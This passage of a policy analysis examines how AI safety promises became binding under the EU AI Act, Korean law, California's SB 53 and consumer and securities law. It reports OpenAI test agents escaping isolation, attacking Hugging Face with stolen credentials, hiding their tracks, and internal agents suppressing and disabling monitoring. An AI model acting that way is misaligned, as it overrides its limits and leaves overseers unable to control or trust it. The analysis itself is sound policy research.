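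Binding rules can also weaken before they apply. The Act has separate duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess borrowers. Most of these duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments known as the AI Omnibus, which legislators adopted before that deadline. The amendments delayed these duties to 2 December 2027. For AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as machinery, they delayed the duties by a year, to 2 August 2028.

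The Commission's main reason for the delay was that companies lacked the technical standards they needed to show compliance. A company cannot sensibly build a testing programme around an unfinished standard. But the delay also means that people rejected by biased hiring systems in 2026 and 2027 go without the protection the original law would have given them.

The delay put companies that prepared on time at a disadvantage. Suppose two firms sell hiring software, and one spends €2 million to comply by August 2026 while the other waits. The firm that waited can postpone the same expense by 16 months. Both firms then have reason to wonder whether the next deadline will also move, so the anticipation effect is likely to be weaker.

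Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause by rewriting its own policy and publishing the result. To delay its rules, the EU needed a proposal from the Commission and agreement between the European Parliament and the member states, which gave opponents months to object. Industry can lobby for such a delay but cannot enact it. The amendments also did not change the duties on general-purpose models, so the developers at the centre of the Seoul commitments gained nothing from the main delay.

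### South Korea's lighter law

South Korea's AI Basic Act has broad coverage but much smaller penalties than the EU's rules. Its safety duties apply to models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations that also meet further government criteria. Developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report on these measures to the science ministry. Large foreign companies without a Korean office must also appoint a local representative whom the ministry can contact.

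In South Korea, if a developer neglects its safety duties, the ministry first orders it to correct the problem. If the developer ignores the order, the ministry can fine it up to about $20,000. A large developer would spend more than that on a few days of legal advice. If the law changes what such a company does, it is more likely because the company wants good relations with the government or does not want the public to see it defy an order.

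The government also announced a grace period for fines of at least a year from 22 January 2026, when the law took effect. At that time the ministry reportedly knew of no model, Korean or foreign, that met all the criteria for the safety duties, so those duties initially applied to no one. That is unlikely to last, because training runs have grown since then.

The law seems to have had little early effect on smaller companies. The Startup Alliance, an industry group, surveyed about 100 Korean AI start-ups in December 2025, a month before the law took effect, and found that only 2% had a plan for complying. The law had been public for a year by then. Many start-ups may have been unsure what it required, because the government was still completing the detailed rules. They also had little reason to find out early, because the fine was small and the government would not collect it for at least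 another year.

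## How voluntary promises become enforceable in US law

The EU and South Korea set duties for developers and leave officials to judge whether a developer has met them. California's SB 53 instead requires a large developer to write its own rules and lets the state fine it for breaking them. Two kinds of law that long predate frontier models can also give a safety promise legal force. Consumer-protection law forbids businesses to deceive the public, and securities law forbids companies to mislead investors. In November 2026, California used consumer-protection law to sue OpenAI.

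### A developer's own rules

SB 53 requires a large developer's safety framework to describe its approach to ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights and the risks from using its own models internally. The statute doesn't specify what the approach should be. A company could set its thresholds so high that no model would reach them for years and still meet the requirement to describe them.

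The framework concerns catastrophic risk, which the statute defines as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model that helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

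Under SB 53, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million, depending on how serious the violation is, if it fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report a critical safety incident, breaks its own framework, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its compliance. A misleading statement is exempt if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. The law also protects employees who work on these risks from retaliation if they report a serious danger, which makes staff disclosures somewhat safer than under the voluntary codes.

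Under California law, a developer can change its framework at any time, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. The Seoul commitments also let a company change its approach if it explains the change, but California can fine a company for breaking whichever version is in force.

When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, the state announced that large developers would have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will assess developers. The law is due to take effect at the start of 2027. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law. A developer that operates in all three states will probably build its reporting around the shortest deadline, at least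 for incidents that more than one law covers.

### The reward for a vague promise

Suppose a developer can promise in its framework either that ten outside experts will test each new model for four weeks before release, or that each model will receive "appropriate external testing". If it later gives six experts three weeks, it has broken the exact promise but probably kept the vague one. A lawyer whose job is to limit the developer's liability will therefore recommend the vague one.

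The fines alone are a modest reason to follow that advice. If a developer made 20 exact promises in its framework, released ten models a year, and had a 5% chance of breaking each promise at each release, it would expect ten breaches a year and fines of at most $10 million. That is 2% of revenue for a company at SB 53's $500 million threshold, but only 0.02% for one with $50 billion in revenue. The larger company has more to fear from the other uses of an exact promise, since anyone who sues it can compare the promise with what it did.

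Some pressures favor more detail. A framework that described no thresholds would not satisfy the statute. Customers may want detail, and a developer that has signed the EU's code of practice has to explain its risk decisions to the AI Office anyway. But none of these requires the company to put the detail in the document that California can enforce.

Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and still describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Keeping the two documents separate lets a company promise more than the law requires without making every extra promise a possible SB 53 violation. It also makes Anthropic's rewrite of the policy a poor test of whether the law encourages vagueness. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause from the voluntary policy and gave reasons other than SB 53, though the change came less than eight weeks after the law took effect.

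### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation that a company had broken SB 53 came in February 2026, about a month after the law took effect. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that the framework required.

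The safeguards in question are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring them for any model with High cyber capability. OpenAI replied, using a phrase from the safety report it released with the model, that they were necessary only when that capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said the report had clarified what it meant.

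The Midas Project interprets OpenAI's framework to mean that the company broke it on the day it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI interprets the framework differently and says compliance depends on whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI said the model had not shown this capability in proxy tests and that its internal experts agreed, but it also said it had no definitive way to measure it. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

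OpenAI therefore treated the absence of demonstrated autonomy as enough to release the model without the extra safeguards. Anthropic had done the reverse with Claude Opus 4, applying the stronger safeguards as a precaution. SB 53 leaves the burden of proof to the developer's framework, so a dispute like this one is hard to settle if the framework doesn't assign that burden.

Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that even if they were, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. This is the better objection, because a company that can clarify a rule while applying it can choose the interpretation that suits the product. Still, an honest drafting mistake would look the same from outside, and OpenAI did publish its interpretation with the model.

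OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with SB 53. The Attorney General's office told *Fortune* it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, considered the alleged breach especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly". The case suggests that even these requirements can be hard to enforce when the company has worded its plan loosely.

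### The attack on Hugging Face

Five months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers while OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models. The test environment was supposed to be isolated from the internet, but the agents got out, used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw to enter the servers, and carried on for about two and a half days. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July, as Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

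According to the state's later complaint, as summarised in Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), about 1,200 agents took part in a message board and some 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. Together they took roughly 17,600 hostile actions, averaging nearly five a minute over the whole attack. OpenAI has said it learned what was happening only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

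The damage was small for an operation of that size. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test, and that they had accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models or applications. OpenAI acknowledged in a report on 26 August that the agents had also compromised parts of its own research infrastructure. It said it was building more isolated test environments, tightening limits on internet access and adding monitoring.

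### Below the reporting threshold

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. That position is consistent with the statute's definition of a critical safety incident. Loss of control over a model, or theft of its weights, counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but only if more than 50 people are killed or seriously injured or the damage exceeds $1 billion. A break-in at another company by 700 agents would therefore not meet the definition unless it injured at least one person.

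One part of the definition requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This part could arguably apply to the Hugging Face attack. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) says the BBC reported that the agents tried to cover their tracks, and OpenAI was testing their ability to hack, not whether they would deceive OpenAI. But hiding from Hugging Face is not the same as deceiving OpenAI, and someone would still have to show that the episode raised the risk of a catastrophe.

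A later disclosure may fit this part of the definition better. Boone writes that in October OpenAI reported finding agents in internal use that could suppress monitoring alerts and disable the monitoring itself. If agents did this by deceiving the company, and raised catastrophic risk enough, the company would have to report it to the state. The public might never see the report, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law.

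SB 1047, an AI safety bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would probably have required a report of the Hugging Face attack. It would have required a report within 72 hours when a model's autonomous behaviour demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if no harm had occurred. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and later the narrower SB 53, thinks choosing the narrower law was a mistake, Pho reports. The argument for a high threshold is that officials could otherwise be overwhelmed by reports of trivial misbehaviour. Requiring reports of unauthorised access to another organisation's systems would meet most of that concern, because such access is fairly easy to recognise and serious in itself.

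### California sues under older laws

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the incident and then subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He sued on 16 November, accusing OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the necessary safeguards (California Attorney General's Office, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

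The first page of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the public-nuisance law lets officials act against something that interferes with the rights of a whole community. The page doesn't cite SB 53, but SB 53 could still matter to the case because the Unfair Competition Law lets a plaintiff treat a breach of another statute as an unlawful business practice.

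Part of the case is about what OpenAI told people. Bonta alleges that these assurances were misleading:

| What OpenAI assured the public, according to the state | What the state alleges |
|---|---|
| It ran experimental tests under strict control and with constant oversight | In the weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources |
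| It monitored its models robustly | It learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days later |
| It tested models in environments secure enough to contain them | Agents reached the public internet, and others gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems |
| It used appropriate safeguards throughout development | It deliberately left out or removed, during training and experiments, protections that its released models have |

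Removing safeguards during a test, as the last allegation describes, isn't careless in itself, because a tester who leaves a filter on learns little about what the model could do without it. The state's case is stronger on containment. A company that removes a dangerous model's protections has more reason to make sure the model can't get out, and OpenAI has accepted that its agents got out.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies. Headwaters Wire reports that one alleged failure was the lack of the continuous, robust monitoring called for in the company's Preparedness Framework, which is also at issue in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. OpenAI adopted the framework in 2023, when no law required one, and a state is now using it in court as evidence of what the company led the public to expect.

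The state also alleges that OpenAI disclosed too little. According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times but had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. If the two figures count the same kind of event, OpenAI had made about a third of them public. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mainly with published material and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Even so, the investigation obtained the figure of more than 80, which no voluntary report had included.

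### What the state could win

Bonta could have sued under SB 53 for a breach of the framework, but that law provides only for a fine. Under the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance law, he can ask a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices. He also wants OpenAI to return money it obtained improperly and give up profits from the alleged violations. For a developer of OpenAI's size, a court order on how it contains and monitors experimental models would probably matter more than any SB 53 fine. Such an order would also set a specific safety standard for one company, which SB 53 does not do.

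The total civil penalty in California's case against OpenAI would depend on how the court counts violations. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that the state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and the company it oversees. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both, the total would be $400,000. If it counted one misleading assurance to each of 100,000 customers as a violation by both, the total would be $500 million.

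Courts have sometimes counted in the second way. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The state had counted individual brochures and other communications as violations of this law and a related false-advertising law. Violations are harder to count for a safety framework on a website than for brochures, so their number may become one of the main disputes in the case if the state wins on liability.

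To prove deception, the state has to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead people, but it doesn't have to prove intent to deceive or that a particular customer relied on a particular sentence. Vague wording helps the company here, as it does under SB 53. The state could use logs and staff rotas to disprove a claim of "constant oversight", but reasonable people can disagree about which safeguards are "appropriate".

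The nuisance claim is more novel. California has used nuisance law against manufacturers before, and in 2017 an appeals court upheld liability for three companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing its dangers. In that case the paint was already on the walls, whereas Bonta has to persuade a judge that OpenAI's future tests threaten the public at large, even though the known attacks hit particular organisations and OpenAI has since changed its test environments. He argues that any computer connected to the internet could be a target and that similar incidents have continued to come to light.

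### OpenAI's response

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the state seemed to be targeting OpenAI alone for a problem that all the leading developers have found in their own models. He said the company had published a technical report and an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. According to Bot Mutiny, he also described most of the incidents as low in severity, with little or no impact, and the company said it had been transparent and responsive with Bonta's office, a claim that contradicts the state's account of the subpoenas.

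The first point is true. The BBC noted that Anthropic, Meta and Google have said their models staged similar attacks. If every careful developer has the same problem, a judge may be less willing to call OpenAI's precautions unreasonable. But this is a poor defence against the claim of deception, because a company that told the public its tests were secure is responsible for that statement whether or not its rivals' tests were secure.

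When the first reports of the suit appeared, no judge had ruled and OpenAI had not answered the complaint. The state's claims remain allegations. OpenAI also faces other legal action over the attack. A legal non-profit has sued it under California's computer crime law, and OpenAI calls that case completely without merit. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, is investigating several AI companies over risks to consumers' digital security.

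The FTC has already turned voluntary privacy promises into binding duties. No general federal law required most American websites to have a privacy policy, but once a company published one, the FTC could treat a breach of it as deception. Facebook settled such a case in 2012 and accepted an order about its future conduct. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. If Bonta wins an order against OpenAI, the largest consequences may likewise come from a later breach of the order.

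A company can avoid breaking its privacy policy by writing one that permits almost everything. Similarly, an AI developer could respond to California's lawsuit by deleting its promise to monitor rather than improving its monitoring.

### Promises to investors

When a company sells shares to the public, its statements about safety can become statements to investors. American companies must file a registration statement before such a sale. In the 10 November 2026 version of its registration statement, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated research in its own safety policy. The company created that threshold for voluntary use, but it can be liable for the registration statement in which the threshold now appears.

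Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers of a company's shares sue if its registration statement misstated an important fact or was misleading because it left something out. They don't have to prove that the company knew. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can be liable too, but they have a defence if they investigated reasonably and believed what the document said. Unlike any of the voluntary codes, this gives people outside the safety team a personal reason to ask for evidence before the company repeats its safety claims.

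Damages can be far larger than the penalties under SB 53. Suppose a company sells 100 million shares at $100 each, and they are worth $90 when buyers sue over a false safety claim. The buyers could seek up to $1 billion, a thousand times SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation. The company would owe less if it could prove that something else caused part of the fall in price.

Omissions matter as well as false statements. A true but incomplete statement in a public safety report, such as the "less than two" that METR criticised in Anthropic's August report, may bring only bad publicity. The same kind of statement in a share offering could lead to a lawsuit if the missing detail mattered to investors. This difference may help explain why Anthropic was more direct in November, although the company also had newer evidence by then.

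Anthropic based its November statement on what it expected from future models, and predictions are harder to challenge than statements of fact. But the Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that an opinion in a registration statement can still mislead if the company doesn't believe it or leaves out facts about its basis that investors would need. Federal law also gives some predictions by public companies special protection, but not those made in an initial public offering.

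Broad assurances are again the safest for the company. Courts often dismiss claims based on phrases such as "we are committed to safety", because no reasonable investor would rely on them. In 2023 an appeals court threw out a class action against Goldman Sachs because it found the bank's statements about its integrity and handling of conflicts of interest too generic to connect with the specific misconduct that later came out.

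Securities law also protects investors, not the people a model might harm. A company that plainly told investors it would release dangerous models would not have misled them. If a company broke a safety promise and its share price didn't fall, buyers would have no loss to recover under Section 11. Securities law therefore encourages candour about danger much more reliably than safety itself, and lawyers preparing a filing have reason to add warnings and remove promises.

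Those warnings can create a different legal risk. In its amended filing, Anthropic warned that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than the entire insurance industry could cover. Two days later, four non-profits quoted the warning in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They argue that the companies know their systems are dangerous and have no realistic plan to control them. Unlike Bonta, private plaintiffs under this law must show that they themselves lost money or property, so the case may fail before a judge weighs Anthropic's warning as evidence.

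## The same practices before and after they became law

Before any law required it, leading AI developers had promised to publish safety frameworks, report on the risks of new models and share information about serious incidents. SB 53 now requires large developers to do all three, and the EU's AI Act has similar requirements. Comparing what each company did before and after its legal duties began gives the most direct evidence of what these laws changed.

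The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, concluded that it was too early to assess the new laws' effects in detail. More evidence exists now, but most of it is about documents.

There was little reason to expect large changes in practice. *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that state bills mirroring industry practice became law while more demanding ones failed. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) likewise described SB 53 as formalising what responsible developers already did, and argued that the law's benefit was that these commitments "can't be abandoned quietly". If so, companies' revisions to their frameworks should now be more open than before.

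### Who published a framework

Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected every public version of the safety frameworks of twelve developers, up to the late summer of 2026. Most of the dates in this table come from that collection:

| Developer | Before August 2025 | August to December 2025, after EU duties began | From January 2026, after SB 53 took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Version 2 (April) | No new version | Separate governance framework (May) |
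| Anthropic | Version 2.2 (May) | Separate compliance framework (19 December) | Version 3.0 (February), then four revisions; compliance framework revised three times |
| Google DeepMind | Version 2.0 (February) | Version 3.0 (September) | Version 3.1 (April) |
| Meta | Version 1.1 (February) | No new version | Version 2, under a new name (April) |
| xAI | Draft (February) | Final version (20 August), revised for SB 53 (30 December) | Revised again (30 June) |
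| Zhipu | None, by METR's count | None | None in Zhu's collection |

Zhipu, Mistral and the other Seoul signatories without a framework appear not to have published one. Zhu's collection covers the same twelve companies that METR had counted nine months earlier, in December 2025.

This is weak evidence against SB 53, which probably did not apply to most of them. Zhipu's revenue, for example, was far below the law's $500 million threshold. Mistral could have written one for the AI Office without publishing it.

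All five Western developers in the table published something new between January and July 2026, before the AI Office gained the power to fine them on 2 August. The timing alone is weak evidence that they were preparing for that date, because Google had also revised its framework twice in 2025. The contents of the documents are better evidence.

### xAI's two rewrites

xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (20 August 2025) concentrated on events that could kill more than 100 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The company's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (30 December 2025) adopted SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, which starts at 50 people killed or seriously injured. The later framework also named specific security measures, such as encrypting model weights, and required the staff responsible for particular risks to carry out periodic audits.

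SB 53 is by far the best explanation for these changes. xAI cited the law, used its definition and published the document two days before the law took effect. But the changes were modest, and xAI kept its numerical limits on dishonesty and on answering restricted biology and chemistry questions.

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), dated 30 June, no longer contains either limit. The company now promises to compare each risk with acceptance criteria that include a safety margin, but it gives no figures. Much of the new text follows the EU's code of practice, whose safety chapter xAI had signed. The framework adds large-scale manipulation to the risks it covers, and xAI promises a full risk assessment at least once a year. xAI had previously described its security as sufficient against "a motivated non-state actor", and it now also plans for insiders and state-sponsored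 attackers.

xAI's framework therefore covers more risks but is harder to check. Losing the loose limit on dishonesty matters little, but an outsider with access to the test could have checked the one on restricted questions. xAI may have given the AI Office figures that it left out of the public version.

The law does not explain every change in the June version, because a company that took its own tests seriously would have made some of them anyway. In December, xAI wrote that its models were still worse at hacking than a human professional, so it relied mainly on training them to refuse harmful requests. In June, it wrote that frontier models could give attackers meaningful help, and it added filters and monitoring.

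### Meta's new promises

Meta had refused to sign the EU's code, but its next framework added more commitments than any other revision Zhu traced. Zhu counted 81 material changes between Meta's February 2025 framework and its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, published in April 2026, and 57 of them were new commitments. A change is material if it alters what a commitment covers, when it applies, who must act, how strongly it binds, what the company discloses or what follows from a bad result.

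Two of the additions closely match SB 53. Meta promises to assess catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models and to send the authorities a summary "as appropriate". It is also developing a way for employees to report specific and substantial dangers to public safety, which is close to the statute's wording. The promise to send summaries is particularly good evidence of the law's influence, but whether Meta has sent any is confidential.

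Other additions go beyond the law. Meta promises to publish a specification of how its models should behave, including whether they accept being shut down, and to test each frontier model against it. It will also report behaviour such as reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the scoring used to train it. Meta had reasons besides SB 53 to rewrite the document, since it was building more capable models by then and outside raters had given it poor marks.

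Meta also changed its rule for high-risk models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and listed the change in its own log. The practical difference may be small, although the new wording sounds much weaker. The older rule also required Meta to reduce the risk to a moderate level, and the newer one allows release only once Meta has done so.

### Anthropic and Microsoft

Anthropic allows an unusually direct comparison because it maintains both a voluntary policy and one for legal compliance. It was the first major developer to publish a plan for complying with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The plan covers cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, as well as sabotage and loss of control.

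Two months later, Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear risks from its voluntary policy, along with references to cyber operations. Williams and Freund suggest that the company may have decided these risks were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic lists no such removal among the changes to its compliance framework. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes nuclear weapons and cyberattacks, so the law probably kept these risks in a public Anthropic document after the company dropped them from its voluntary policy.

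The law did much less to keep the thresholds from changing. Anthropic changed the threshold for automated research in its compliance framework in June 2026 and again in July, when it said the change was meant to match its voluntary policy. A company can therefore change its voluntary policy first and then change the enforceable document to match. Zhu found that Anthropic has also removed the framework's three earlier versions from its website, so readers can see a list of changes but cannot check it against the old text.

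Microsoft lowered one of its promises to the legal minimum. It had committed to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, but in February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve, saying the change was "to align with regulatory obligations". SB 53 and the EU's code both require a review once a year. This is one of the few cases in which a company named the law as its reason for a change.

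### Counting the changes

Zhu traced individual commitments through twelve revisions, six published before 2026 and six since. Adding up the figures for each period gives this:

| Material changes | Six revisions before 2026 | Six revisions since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weakened, removed or moved to another document | 113 | 117 |
| Strengthened | 31 | 45 |
| Added | 52 | 121 |

Companies weakened about as many commitments in the second period as in the first, but they added more than twice as many. Meta accounts for nearly half of the later additions. Without Meta, the later revisions contain 106 weakened commitments and 96 new or stronger ones. The counts treat all commitments as equal, so a new promise to publish a summary offsets the loss of a promise to halt development.

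Zhu also tested whether companies abandon commitments quietly. For each change, Zhu checked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction. The accounts failed this test for 60% of changes before 2026 and 67% since then, even though SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change. The data cover only three revisions before 2026 and five since, so the rise may mean nothing, but there is no sign of the improvement that Anthropic expected.

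Part of the reason is that a company can justify revising its framework without listing each change. Zhu proposes requiring such a list. Anthropic already publishes marked-up copies of most of its revisions, though it did not publish one for the largest, in February 2026.

xAI gave no account at all of its June revision, in which Zhu found 44 material changes. SB 53's 30 days would have run out at the end of July. Zhu did not examine whether xAI had broken the law, and the statute does not define a material modification, but this looks like an easy case for the Attorney General to ask about.

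The coding deserves some caution. Versions of Claude did the first round and the checks, and no person other than Zhu coded the changes independently. The models often disagreed with Zhu about whether a company had fully or only partly announced a change. Relying only on Claude could also bias the results, because the study covers Anthropic, which makes Claude.

### Reports on new models

The report that SB 53 requires with each new or substantially modified frontier model must, for large developers, include the results of safety assessments, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Most of the companies already published something similar:

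| Developer | Up to July 2025 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Released GPT-4.1 without a system card | Published a system card with GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) |
| Anthropic | Published a system card with Claude Opus 4 | Added regular risk reports from February 2026 |
| Google | Published Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card about three weeks late | Published a model card and a separate safety report for Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) |
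| Meta | Published a model card with Llama 4 | Published a safety and preparedness report for Muse Spark (April 2026) |
| xAI | Released Grok 4 without a model card | Published Grok 4's card in August 2025 and another with Grok 4.1 in November |
| Zhipu | Published technical papers, mostly about performance | Continued to do so |

Google and xAI improved before SB 53 took effect. xAI published Grok 4's model card 18 days after the EU's duties began, but also after weeks of criticism from researchers at rival companies. The EU requires documentation for the AI Office, not a public card, so the criticism explains xAI's decision to publish at least as well as the law does.

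The case that the law changed what developers do is stronger with Meta. The company announced the Muse Spark report in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), together with a new framework in which it promises a similar report for every frontier release. SB 53 had made such reports compulsory three months earlier.

Anthropic made some of its additions because its models were becoming more capable. According to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a page where the company logs its revisions, it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed the threshold for automated research. When it released Claude Opus 4.5, it therefore promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every clearly more capable model, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The broader risk reports that began that month may owe more to the law. Williams and Freund note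 that they contain much the same information as California's confidential summaries and the reports that the EU's code requires, so a company that already has to write those can publish a version with little extra work.

### Serious incidents

Before SB 53, companies promised less about incidents and mostly chose for themselves what to disclose. The law gives them 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

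| Developer | Before January 2026 | Since |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Published reports on people misusing its models | Disclosed the Hugging Face attack; California alleges 27 public disclosures against more than 80 losses of control |
| Anthropic | Published reports on people misusing its models | Disclosed that Claude had gained access to three outside organisations |
| Google | Published reports on people misusing its models | Said its models had staged similar attacks |
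| Meta | Published reports on influence campaigns on its platforms | Said its models had staged similar attacks; promises to report critical incidents "as appropriate" |
| xAI | Wrote that it "may" notify law enforcement of an imminent threat | Promises that it "will" give authorities any incident report the law requires |
| Zhipu | No framework describing a policy | No framework describing a policy |

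The companies disclosed more in 2026, but the attacks explain this better than SB 53 does. California said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold. Hugging Face had detected the intruders and could have told the public itself, so OpenAI had little to gain from silence. After OpenAI disclosed its problem, the other developers could admit to theirs with less damage to their reputations.

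xAI's change of wording probably does come from the new laws, but a promise to file the reports that the law requires adds nothing to the law. The confidential reports would be much better evidence. From 2027, California's emergency services office must publish anonymised totals each year, which will show whether companies report anything at all.

### Promises that no law covered

Neither SB 53 nor the EU's Act requires a developer to name in advance the point at which it would stop, and Anthropic withdrew its pledge to do so. SB 53 requires companies to describe how they use outside assessors, but not to let outsiders test their models. In 2023, OpenAI promised to continue enabling research and government access to its models. Its April 2025 framework kept only the option of using outside evaluators, and the framework's list of twelve changes did not include this one.

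Developers sometimes make their wording vaguer for reasons other than legal liability. Google's threshold for AI-accelerated research had given doubling the 2020–2024 pace as an example of a substantial acceleration. In September 2025, a week before Newsom signed SB 53, Google removed the example and referred only to "historical rates", while announcing that it had "sharpened" its definitions. Google could have been anticipating the law, but OpenAI and Anthropic had also loosened commitments before the bill was final.

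### The chemical industry's code

Voluntary codes in other industries have longer records, and one closely resembles the AI codes. In 1989 the main US chemical trade association created Responsible Care, a code that all its members had to adopt. The industry's reputation had fallen after a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Nash surveyed American trade associations and found that codes of this kind tend to appear in industries the public considers unsafe or untrustworthy.

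Responsible Care listed more than 100 management practices but let each company choose its own targets, much as the Seoul commitments let developers choose their thresholds. Companies assessed themselves every year. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the code, but by 2000 it had never done so.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) tested whether members polluted less, which they could do because a federal law required factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals. Their data covered 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, starting before the code existed. Of these companies, 130 took part in the code in 1990 and 160 did by 1996.

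They first weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a facility of a given size in a given line of business would normally release:

relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions

A positive result means a facility is dirtier than similar ones. King and Lenox averaged these results for each company, giving more weight to its larger facilities, and measured how the average changed from year to year.

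Companies in Responsible Care were dirtier than comparable companies when the programme began, and King and Lenox found in their main analysis that they then improved more slowly. A second analysis compared each company with itself before and after it joined or left. Companies again improved more slowly while they were members, but the difference was no longer statistically significant, partly because few companies joined or left. King and Lenox were therefore more confident that the code had not helped its members than that it had made them worse.

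The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the same decade, but that total alone doesn't show that the code worked. King and Lenox found that improvement sped up after 1990 mainly among companies outside the programme. Campaigners may have turned their attention to these non-members, in which case the code did some good indirectly. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

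The research may have helped to change Responsible Care. It gave critics figures, and Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that the industry responded by pointing to a new management system and a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* cites a federal report that credited King and Lenox with a direct role in improving Responsible Care.

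### The 33/50 programme

In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. About 1,300 took part, and releases had halved by 1994.

The headline result overstates the programme's effect. The EPA measured reductions from 1988, three years before it launched the programme, so cuts that companies had already made counted towards the goal. A separate law was also already phasing out two of the 17 chemicals because they damage the ozone layer.

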